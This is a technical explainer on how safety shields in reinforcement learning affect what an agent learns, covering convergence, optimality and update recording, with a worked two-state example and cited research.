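# How Shielding Changes What a Reinforcement Learning Agent Learns

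## What a shield does to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent picks an action, then receives a new state and a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. In a car or on a factory robot, some errors are too serious to make even once. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalising unsafe actions through the reward does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them, even at steps where it is not exploring and chooses the best action it currently knows.

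A shield is a program that lets an action reach the environment only if a formal safety rule permits it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications. Control researchers usually call a program in this role a "safety filter" or "safeguard".

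A shield's purpose is safety, but it also affects learning. An agent learns from the consequences of actions, and with a shield in place, the action executed may not be the one the agent chose. The shield therefore changes the agent's experience, the updates the learning algorithm computes from that experience, and the agent's behaviour at the end of training.

### States, returns and action values

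The standard description of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each state either a single action or a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for every action.

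The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows its effect in a corridor of three cells, where stepping out at the far end earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only that final step has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, both directions are worth 1 in the middle cell, because an agent that walks the wrong way can still turn round, so the values give no guidance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step towards the goal is worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the three cells, which gives the agent a reason to take the shortest route.

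Those numbers are action values. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The action value under the best possible policy is written $Q^*(s,a)$. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in each state.

Most of a shield's effects on learning appear in a two-state MDP that is small enough to work through by hand. Every episode starts in state A, and the discount factor is 0.9.

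| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | 6 | the episode ends |
| A | enter | 0 | the agent is in state B |
| B | cross | 8 | the episode ends |
| B | retreat | 2 | the episode ends |
| B | leap | 20 | the episode ends, and the agent has broken the safety rule |

For example, a robot may walk around a gorge or enter it. Walking around returns 6. If the robot enters, it can then cross for a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, retreat for 1.8, or leap for 18. The reward function doesn't penalize leaping, so an ordinary agent will learn to leap.

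### How the agent learns its values

The agent does not know the table. It has to estimate action values from the steps it takes, and Q-learning is the best-known way of doing so. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry in its list of estimates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the correction. The first two terms in the brackets form the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state under the current estimates. If the episode has ended, there is no next state, and the target is the reward alone.

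SARSA differs in one place. Its target uses the value of the action $a'$ that the policy actually picks in the next state, where Q-learning uses the maximum:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose there is no shield and the estimates in state B have reached 8, 2 and 20. The agent enters, then retreats as an exploratory action. Q-learning moves its estimate for "enter" towards $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, and SARSA moves its estimate towards $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Q-learning estimates the value of "enter" assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, while SARSA estimates its value under the agent's current behaviour, including exploration.

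Off-policy and on-policy methods differ in the data they can learn from. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can use data from any source, including older versions of the policy or the logs of another system. An on-policy method such as SARSA assumes that the data come from the current policy. Both have convergence guarantees when the value estimates are stored in a table. According to Murphy, Q-learning requires the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace. For SARSA to reach the optimal values, the agent's random exploration must also fade out over time. A shield may complicate the requirement of infinite visits, because an action it blocks never runs.

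Policy-gradient methods take another route and adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network. In the simplest such method, REINFORCE, the agent plays a whole episode, and for each step $k$ the algorithm then makes the change

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \gamma^{k-1} G_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

where $G_k$ is the discounted return from step $k$ onwards. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action $a_k$ more probable in state $s_k$, and the return decides how far to go in that direction. After an episode of "enter" and "cross", both actions get a push of weight 7.2; after "long", that action gets a push of weight 6. REINFORCE is on-policy, since the formula is a correct estimate of the gradient only if the policy itself produced the actions.

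All of these rules work from a record of what happened. Q-learning uses the learning tuple $(s, a, r, s')$, which contains the state, action, reward and next state. SARSA adds the next action, and REINFORCE keeps the whole episode. The meaning of $a$ is unambiguous when there is no shield.

### The rule and the shield

A safety rule has to be precise enough for a program to enforce. A common language for such rules is linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X for "at the next step", G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The rule in the two-state example is

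$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{leap}$$

or, in words, "at every step, the action is not leap". It is a safety property in the technical sense, because any violation shows up after a finite number of steps and nothing that happens later can repair it.

A synthesis program computes the shield from the rule and a model of the environment, usually before training starts. The model can be much coarser than the real environment, as long as it keeps the features that matter for safety. The program finds the states from which a violation is unavoidable, and the shield blocks the actions that could lead to them.

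That calculation is trivial in the two-state example, but in general a shield has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, the outflow varies from 0 to 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. That level is still safe, but opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can be closed again.

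Their shield is also the most permissive safe shield, the one that blocks the fewest actions. It blocks an action only if safety could no longer be guaranteed afterward. In the two-state example, it blocks only "leap" in state B.

Where wind or a faulty sensor makes some risk unavoidable, a shield cannot guarantee safety, but it can use probabilities to decide which actions to permit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The paper's shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones.

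The phrase "and then behaves as safely as possible" matters because a learning agent may not behave that way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one action carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster each time, and the specification allows a total risk of 10 per cent over four steps. Taking the action once is within the limit, but the shield checks each step separately, so it permits the action every time. An agent that takes it at all four steps has about a 34 per cent chance of disaster. A threshold on single actions therefore does not bound the risk over a whole episode.

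More basically, Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to the model, so the shield does not protect against a hazard that the model leaves out.

### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act at one of two points. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of the safe actions in the current state to pick from. Practitioners also call this action masking. In state B the list is "cross, retreat", so the agent cannot propose a leap, and whichever action it chooses is carried out. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. Masked versions exist for several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (a policy-gradient method) and deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table). Könighofer and colleagues warn that integration can be hard for algorithms that have no masked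 version.

A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen. The agent selects from all actions, blocked ones included, and the shield checks the selection. If it is safe, it goes through unchanged. If it is unsafe, the shield sends a safe action in its place. Two actions now belong to the same step: the proposed action, which the policy selected, and the executed action, which reached the environment. A step at which they differ is an override, and the substitute is the fallback action. In symbols, with $f$ for the function that picks the fallback,

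$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if the proposed action } a \text{ is safe in } s,\\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The designer can choose $f$ in several ways. Pranger and Könighofer list a fixed action such as braking or doing nothing, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action with the highest current Q-value, which disturbs the learned policy least. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest Q-value, since a Q-learning agent already holds the values needed to find its best permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues, in the original framework, use an arbitrary but fixed safe action. They also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

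In the two-state example, the post-posed shield replaces "leap" with "retreat", and a variant replaces it with "cross". The two shields are equally safe, and each blocks exactly one action. But they are very different for the agent, because proposing "leap" earns a reward of 2 under one and 8 under the other.

A post-posed shield is attractive because it works with almost any agent. It needs no special version of the learning algorithm, and an engineer can attach it to a finished policy that no longer learns. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent needs no information about the shield. As long as the agent proposes only safe actions, it behaves as it would without a shield.

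A learning agent, however, also proposes unsafe actions, especially early in training, when it is often experimenting. Pranger and Könighofer note that post-posed shielding may bias the learning signal whenever the shield corrects an action. In the example, the agent in state B proposes "leap", the shield executes "retreat", the environment returns a reward of 2, and the episode ends. The state and reward in the learning tuple are clear, but the action could be either "leap" or "retreat". If the algorithm records "leap", the agent learns that leaping earns 2, which is true only with the shield in place. If it records "retreat", the agent learns the correct reward for retreating but nothing about the action it proposed. The algorithm could also update the entries for both actions or penalize the blocked proposal, and the choice affects which actions the agent ends up proposing.

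### What a practitioner has to find out

A finished policy that proposes "enter" in state A and "leap" in state B earns a return of 1.8 behind the shield that substitutes "retreat". Behind the variant that substitutes "cross", it earns 7.2, the most any agent can earn here without breaking the rule. With no shield, it earns 18 but breaks the rule in every episode. Since the same policy produces all three returns, a reported return means little unless the reader knows which shield, if any, was running.

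The convergence guarantees for Q-learning and SARSA assume an MDP with fixed probabilities. A shield whose behaviour does not change over time still satisfies this assumption, because the environment and shield together form another MDP, called the shielded MDP. If the agent converges, it converges to a solution of the shielded MDP rather than the original MDP.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) separates the learner's proposal policy from the executed actions and measures performance as the expected discounted return of the agent, shield and environment running together. This is the right measure for a system that will keep its shield, but it doesn't show how much the shield contributes to that return.

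A policy trained with a shield may take unsafe actions when the shield is off, because training may not have taught it to avoid the actions the shield blocked. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways of updating the agent after the shield overrides an action, one with a penalty for the unsafe proposal and one without. They found that neither guarantees a final policy free of unsafe actions, and concluded that the shield has to stay on after training.

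## Check that the shielded problem can be learned

The convergence guarantees for Q-learning and SARSA hold in the shielded MDP only if its probabilities depend on the current state and action alone. Some safe shields violate this condition. Even when an algorithm converges, it finds the best policy the shield permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

### The product of shield and environment

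Many shields have a memory. The one for the water tank, for instance, has to keep track of how long ago the valve last changed. Such a shield has a state $q$ of its own, which it updates at every step from the environment's state and the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the pair $(s,q)$ as the state of one larger process, the product MDP. Write $e$ for the executed action, which now depends on $s$, $q$ and the proposed action $a$, and $\delta$ for the rule that updates the shield's memory. Then

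$$P'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,e) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q,s,e),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad r'\big((s,q),a\big) = r(s,e).$$

The agent proposes $a$, the environment responds to $e$, and the shield's memory updates. The construction is simpler with a preemptive shield, because each product state has only the actions that the shield permits there.

Everything on the right-hand side depends only on $s$, $q$ and $a$. The product is therefore an ordinary MDP, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on this one.

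In the two-state example the shield needs no memory, so the product has the same two states as the original. Only the entries that involve the leap change:

| Optimal action value | No shield | Shield substitutes "retreat" | Shield substitutes "cross" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross, in B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| retreat, in B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| leap, in B | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| enter, in A | 18 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| long, in A | 6 | 6 | 6 |

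Q-learning converges to the values in the column for the shield in use, provided it credits each reward to the proposed action. It must also visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and the product MDP determines which pairs exist and what counts as a visit. Proposing "leap" in state B counts as a visit to that pair, whichever action then runs. With a preemptive shield, the pair does not exist, so the agent need not visit it.

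The construction preserves any guarantee the algorithm already has but adds none. Q-learning with a table has a convergence proof, but Q-learning with a neural network has no such general proof, with or without a shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues set three conditions. The agent must have access to the shield's state, the shield must stay the same throughout training, and the substitute for a blocked action must come from a fixed probability distribution. A practitioner can violate any of these without noticing, because the shield keeps the agent just as safe either way.

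### When the agent cannot see the shield's memory

Suppose the agent controlling the water tank sees the water level and the position of the valve, but not the time since the valve last moved. The tank holds 50 litres, the valve is open, and the agent proposes "close". If the valve opened one second ago, it has to stay open, so the shield executes "open" and the tank holds between 50 and 52 litres a second later. If the valve has been open for three seconds, the shield allows "close" and the tank holds between 49 and 50 litres a second later. As far as the agent can tell, it took the same action in the same state both times.

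The agent might treat this as randomness and learn an average. But the average depends on its own behaviour. The transition probability that it experiences is

$$\sum_q \Pr\nolimits_\pi(q \mid s)\; P\big(s' \mid s,\, e(s,q,a)\big),$$

where $\Pr_\pi(q \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ at which the shield's memory is in state $q$. A policy that switches the valve often will mostly meet 50 litres with the timer still running, and will find that "close" rarely works. A policy that switches seldom will find that it nearly always works. So each time the policy changes, the apparent environment changes as well, and the algorithm has no fixed set of probabilities to converge on.

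The hidden timer also affects planning. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, and because the timer is hidden, the agent can't tell whether it currently has a choice.

The remedy is to add the shield's state to the agent's observation. This is a small addition for the tank. The safety rule translates into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and tracks progress towards a violation. Its six states record the valve's position and how long the valve has been in that position. The model of the water level has 100 states, one per litre. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield from the 600 combinations of these states, plus one state for a violation and one for behaviour that the model rules out, which makes 602 in total. The agent already sees the water level, so only the automaton's state needs to be added.

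The memory a shield needs can grow quickly with the rule. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained agents on the video game Seaquest under the rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes an automaton with 31 states. They describe the environment state and automaton state together as the minimum information an agent needs to learn an optimal safe policy. In Seaquest, however, they did not give the agent the automaton's state, and instead used a recurrent neural network, which summarises the history of the game and can learn to count the steps. This may be the only option for an engineer who cannot expose the shield's state, although the convergence proof no longer applies.

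Some shields need no memory. If the rule only restricts what may happen in a single step, as "never leap" does, its automaton has one state besides the error state. Alshiekh and colleagues show that if the latest observation also determines the state of the safety model, the shield needs no memory. The agent then needs to see only the environment's state.

A post-posed shield keeps an agent safe even if the agent has no information about the shield. This is enough for a finished policy, but the convergence argument fails when the agent is still learning and the shield has memory.

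### When the shield or the substitute changes

Suppose training starts with a cautious shield that blocks both "cross" and "leap" in state B and substitutes "retreat". The agent proposes "cross" 1,000 times and receives a reward of 2 each time. An engineer then loosens the shield, so that "cross" goes through and earns 8. Suppose also that the learning rate shrinks so that each estimate is the average of all rewards so far, which meets the conditions for Q-learning. The agent now has to propose "cross" more than 3,500 further times before its estimate passes 6.67, the level above which entering B is better than taking the long way round. Until then, its estimates in state A favor staying out of B, so it only reaches B, where it could correct its estimate, through exploratory steps.

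The algorithm would recover eventually, because this shield changed once and then stayed fixed. The argument of Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't cover a shield that keeps changing, such as the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which the program revises as new data come in. Goodall and Belardinelli cover some shields that change during learning. They prove that the action values in their method converge with probability 1 even while the algorithm is still learning the shield, because the shield converges to a final set of permitted actions. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and non-negative, and that any excessive risk shows up within a finite number of steps.

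A shield may pick the substitute at random, and its choice may depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and any ranking of actions that the agent submitted. The probabilities must stay constant for any given combination of these. For example, if the shield flips a coin to replace "leap" with either "cross" or "retreat", proposing "leap" is worth 5 on average, and Q-learning will learn that value.

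One fallback that Pranger and Könighofer list, the safe action with the highest current Q-value, violates the condition because that action can change as the agent learns. Early in training, the agent may have tried only "retreat", so its estimates are 2 for "retreat" and 0 for "cross", and the shield replaces "leap" with "retreat". Once the agent has tried "cross" a few times, the shield replaces "leap" with "cross" instead, which yields 8. This is probably harmless in a problem this small, since the order of the safe actions soon stops changing and the substitute is fixed from then on. But that would have to be shown separately for each algorithm, which is unnecessary with a fixed substitute such as braking.

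### When the result is the best safe policy

The product argument shows that an algorithm converges, but not how good the result is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a safety filter does not reduce final performance. Many researchers have assumed that it does, and control engineers had reported that a policy trained without regard to its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and trigger repeated overrides.

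They begin with a safety-critical MDP, an ordinary MDP with a set $F$ of failure states. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

$$\Pr\,[\,s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t\,] = 1.$$

This is stricter than the constrained MDP, the usual formulation in safe reinforcement learning. A constrained MDP limits the expected total cost of violations, so it allows an occasional disaster.

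Staying out of $F$ takes foresight. A car speeding towards a cliff has not failed yet, but it may already be too late to brake. Oh and colleagues therefore define the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states outside $F$ in which the agent always has some action that is certain to keep it inside the set. From any state outside $\Omega^*$, no policy can avoid failure with certainty. If one could, adding the states from which it succeeds would make a larger safe set, and $\Omega^*$ would not be the largest. The safe actions in a state follow directly:

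$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\,a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\,\}.$$

A perfect safety filter $\phi$ takes a state $s$ and a proposed action $a$ and returns the action to execute. In every state of $\Omega^*$, it returns the proposed action if that action is safe, and a different, safe action otherwise. In shielding terms, it is a post-posed version of the most permissive safe shield. It has no memory because its output depends only on $s$ and $a$, so an engineer would have to add the valve's timer to the environment's state to fit the water tank into this framework.

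The filtered MDP is the environment as the agent experiences it through the filter. Its states are those in $\Omega^*$, and its probabilities and rewards are

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

Oh and colleagues assume that $\Omega^*$ is not empty, that every training episode starts inside it, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Their theorem then has three parts:

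1. *Safety.* Whatever algorithm runs, and whatever policies it tries along the way, the agent never leaves $\Omega^*$.
2. *Convergence.* Any algorithm that converges on discounted MDPs with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. *Optimality.* If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve in the original environment.

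Safety follows by induction, since each executed action keeps the agent in $\Omega^*$. The convergence proof essentially repeats the product argument. It also requires the algorithm's own conditions, such as suitable learning rates and enough exploration, to hold in the filtered MDP.

Optimality is the new part, and its proof compares two equations. If $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy, then in the filtered MDP

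$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\big\{\, r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)]\,\big\},$$

and for the best safe policy in the original environment

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a]\,\big\}.$$

The upper equation takes the maximum over all proposals, and the lower one takes it over safe actions only. The filter replaces each unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe proposals alone, so both maxima cover the same set of executed actions. In state B, with "retreat" as the substitute, the upper equation takes the maximum of 8, 2 and 2, the lower one takes the maximum of 8 and 2, and both give 8. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, an equation of this kind has only one bounded solution, so the best values agree in every state. A policy executes the same actions in the filtered MDP as it does when run through the filter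 in the original environment, so it earns the same return in both, which completes the proof.

"Optimal" here means achieving the best safe return, which in the two-state example is 7.2, not the 18 for leaping. The theorem's guarantee applies to the policy and the filter together, so a policy that proposes "enter" and then "leap" counts as optimal behind the shield that substitutes "cross". Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training the policy with the filter and deploying the two together. The guarantee concerns only the limit of training, so it doesn't show how long an agent will take to learn.

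### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. Both use a small car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it follows the edge of a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall. The agent receives 72 sensor readings per step in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to calculate the maximal safe set exactly, so the researchers approximated it with neural networks.

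They built two filters from the same learned fallback policy. The value-based filter uses a network's estimate of whether the situation is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can come to a virtual standstill without a collision. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so a successful rollout proves that the action is safe.

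The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. The comparison included SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an established method that limits expected cost. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

| Method | Violations in training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
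|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | none in either task | level with the best | clearly the highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | some, fewer than either unfiltered method | level with the best | about the same as unfiltered SAC |
| SAC without a filter | most in Circle, second-most in Goal | level with the best | below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | most in Goal, second-most in Circle | much lower, level only after longer training | very low, about the same as unfiltered SAC after longer training |

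The rollout-based filter had no violations, which strongly supports the safety part of the theorem, but violations were counted only while the task policy trained. The safety policy behind both filters had already trained for two million steps in simulation, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy. Anyone using either filter on a physical car would first have to obtain that safety policy.

The results on return are consistent with the optimality part but don't test it closely. The best safe return is unknown in both tasks, so the experiments can't show that the filtered agents reached it. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, since the value-based one makes errors and the rollout-based one may reject a safe action if the fallback policy fails to stop the car in time. The advantage over unfiltered SAC in Circle must have another source, because under the theorem a filtered agent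 can do no better than the best safe policy. Unfiltered SAC most likely settled on a worse policy. CPO is also a weaker baseline than it might appear, because its hidden layers had 64 units and SAC's had 256.

### What a stricter shield costs

The optimality result assumes that the filter blocks no safe actions. Suppose the shield in the two-state example also blocks "cross", perhaps because its model of the gorge is too coarse to distinguish a sound bridge from a rotten one. The agent can then only "retreat" from state B, so entering B is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and the best choice in A is the long way round. The best return falls by one sixth, from 7.2 to 6.

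An over-strict shield does not affect safety or convergence. The proof of optimality still works with the permitted actions in place of the safe ones, but it now shows only that the agent will find the best policy the shield permits. This makes an over-strict shield hard to detect from training alone, because the return rises and levels off at 6, just as it would if 6 were the most that any safe agent could earn.

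The number of actions a shield blocks is a poor predictor of how much return is lost. A shield that blocks "retreat" and "leap" but permits "cross" leaves the best return at 7.2, even though it blocks as many actions as the shield that reduces the return by a sixth. A restriction lowers the best return only if every best safe policy uses a blocked action. If one shield permits every action that another permits, the best return under it is at least as high.

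Even the most permissive shield that a synthesis program can compute may be too strict for the real environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given the model. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, allowing that action could lead to an unavoidable violation. The real environment may be safer than that. If the real inflow to the water tank never exceeded 1 litre a second, half the model's maximum, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield's limit would still be 93. Oh and colleagues define their perfect filter on the real environment, so a shield of this kind meets their definition only if the model is exact in every respect that matters for safety.

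Some shields are too strict because of how they measure risk. Goodall and Belardinelli criticise an earlier method, Recovery RL, for judging an action by the risk that follows if the agent continues with its current mix of task and recovery behaviour. An action can then appear dangerous only because the agent hasn't yet learned to act well afterwards. Their method judges an action by the risk if the safest available policy took over next, which allows more actions.

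If the environment is small enough to model in full, an engineer can compute the best return under the shield and compare it with the best return under the safety rule alone. For larger environments, the engineer can instead loosen the shield in simulation, retrain the agent, and see whether the return rises without the agent breaking the rule.

### Rules that allow a small risk

The rules discussed so far are ones the agent must never break. If every action carries some risk, the maximal safe set is empty and the theorem of Oh and colleagues does not apply. A shield that allows no risk is then useless, and where only a few actions are risk-free, it may leave the agent with almost nothing to do. The designer has to allow some probability of failure over the whole run, and the state has to include more information.

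Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show why with a five-state MDP in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The agent moves to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the rule allows a total risk of 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whether left or right, is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which the shield cannot observe. No shield can therefore both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone. With a limit of zero, the classical shield does both.

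A risk budget solves the problem by making the agent commit itself in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the state to a pair $(s,b)$, where $b$ is the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. Along with each action, the agent chooses a budget $b'(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

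$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b'(s') \le b \qquad \text{and} \qquad b'(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The agent can randomise over actions, in which case the limit applies to the average. In the example with two rooms, it starts with a budget of 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, because $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. The fatal action is then available on the left but not on the right.

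Like the valve timer, the budget affects which actions the shield permits but is missing from the environment's state, and adding it to the state turns the problem back into an MDP. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the state and budget stays within the limit. They also prove that if the lowest risks are known exactly, the best such policy is also the best safe policy for the original problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to transition probabilities estimated from data by requiring the budgets to balance under the worst probabilities that are plausible given the data.

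The 2025 budget method makes the learning problem larger, since the agent has to learn how to divide its risk as well as how to act. Goodall and Belardinelli offer a simpler scheme that gives each step a small risk allowance and keeps the total within the overall limit. In theory this scheme can earn less reward, because the agent reaches only the best policy under the step-by-step allowances. In practice it earned more than the budget method in all four environments where they compared the two, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs and 1.00 against 0.93 in a bridge crossing. They attribute the difference to the budget method's action space, which grows quickly with the number of actions and possible next states.

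## Choose which action the update records

After an override, a learning tuple can hold either the proposed action $a$ or the executed action $e$. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ always result from $e$, but a value-based algorithm such as Q-learning can credit them to $a$, to $e$ or to both. This choice determines which values the algorithm converges to, and one common combination makes the agent keep proposing a blocked action forever.

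*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods with hard safety guarantees and names four options for what the agent learns from. The "naive" tuple contains the proposed action, and the "safe action" tuple contains the executed one. The "adaption penalty" tuple is the naive tuple with an override penalty subtracted from the reward. Under "both", the agent learns from the adaption penalty tuple and the safe action tuple. The survey lists 13 general-purpose methods that replace or project actions and use one of these tuples. Eleven record the proposed action, six of them with a penalty, and two record the executed action.

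### Recording the proposed action

If the tuple contains the proposed action, the algorithm applies the ordinary Q-learning update to $Q(s,a)$ and treats the shield as part of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues cite a result by Gros and colleagues (2020) that Q-learning needs no modification with this tuple. If the shield meets the conditions for a product MDP, the estimates converge to the optimal values of the shielded MDP.

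If the shield always replaces a blocked action with the same fallback, the blocked action's value converges to the fallback's, so "leap" is worth 2 if the fallback is "retreat". A blocked action can therefore never be worth more than the best safe action, and an agent that picks the highest-valued action loses no reward. The blocked action ties with the best safe action whenever the fallback is that action, so "leap" and "cross" are both worth 8 if the fallback is "cross".

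In practice the agent can favour "leap" for a long time, even though the estimates for the two actions converge. Suppose the estimate for "leap" starts at 20, the learning rate is 0.1, and the estimate for "cross" has already reached 8. After $n$ proposals the estimate for "leap" is $8 + 12 \times 0.9^n$, which approaches 8 but never falls below it. The agent keeps proposing "leap", the shield keeps executing "cross", and every episode earns the full 7.2, so the preference for "leap" does no harm as long as the shield runs.

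Recording proposed actions also wastes some data. If a robot has ten actions and the shield replaces seven of them with braking, a table-based agent has to estimate the value of braking eight times, each time from separate experience.

### Recording the executed action

The alternative is to credit the outcome to the action that caused it:

$$Q(s,e) \leftarrow Q(s,e) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,e)\,\big].$$

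This is appealing because retreating from state B earns 2 whether or not a shield is running, so the tuple accurately describes the environment. Q-learning is off-policy, so it doesn't matter that the agent had proposed a different action.

The problem comes from actions that never run. Q-learning corrects only the table entry for the state-action pair in the tuple. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) makes this explicit by multiplying the correction by an indicator that is zero for every other pair. Under a strict shield, no tuple contains "leap" in state B, so its entry keeps its initial value, but the maximum in the target still includes it.

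Suppose that value is 20. It may come from earlier training without a shield, from a deliberately high starting value (a common way to encourage exploration), or from a shield that let "leap" through before an engineer corrected it. Training with "retreat" as the fallback then goes as follows:

1. In state A, the target for "enter" is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. The long way round is worth 6, so the agent enters.
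2. In state B, the agent proposes "leap", which has the highest estimate. The shield executes "retreat", and the environment returns a reward of 2.
3. The algorithm moves the estimate for "retreat" towards 2. The estimate for "leap" is still 20, and the next episode goes the same way.

The agent earns 1.8 per episode, when it could earn 7.2 by crossing or 6 by never entering. Exploration does not help, because even after the agent tries "cross" and learns that it is worth 8, it still values "leap" at 20 and returns to "leap" as soon as it stops exploring.

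Because the blocked entries never change, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a different MDP, where each blocked action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting value. If "leap" starts at $x$, "enter" converges to $0.9 \times \max(8, x)$, which is correct for any $x$ up to 8 and too high for any $x$ above 8.

A starting value of 0 is therefore harmless in the example only because the rewards are positive. Many control tasks use negative rewards. If crossing gave a reward of −2 and retreating gave −8, the blocked action's value of 0 would be higher than either, and the agent would fall into the same loop even with ordinary starting values.

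A good fallback action can hide the error. If the shield substitutes "cross", the agent still values "enter" at 18 and still proposes "leap", but it receives 7.2. The overestimate lowers the agent's return only when it changes a decision. If the reward for crossing were 5 instead of 8, entering would be worth 4.5 at best, but the agent would still prefer it to going round, which is worth 6.

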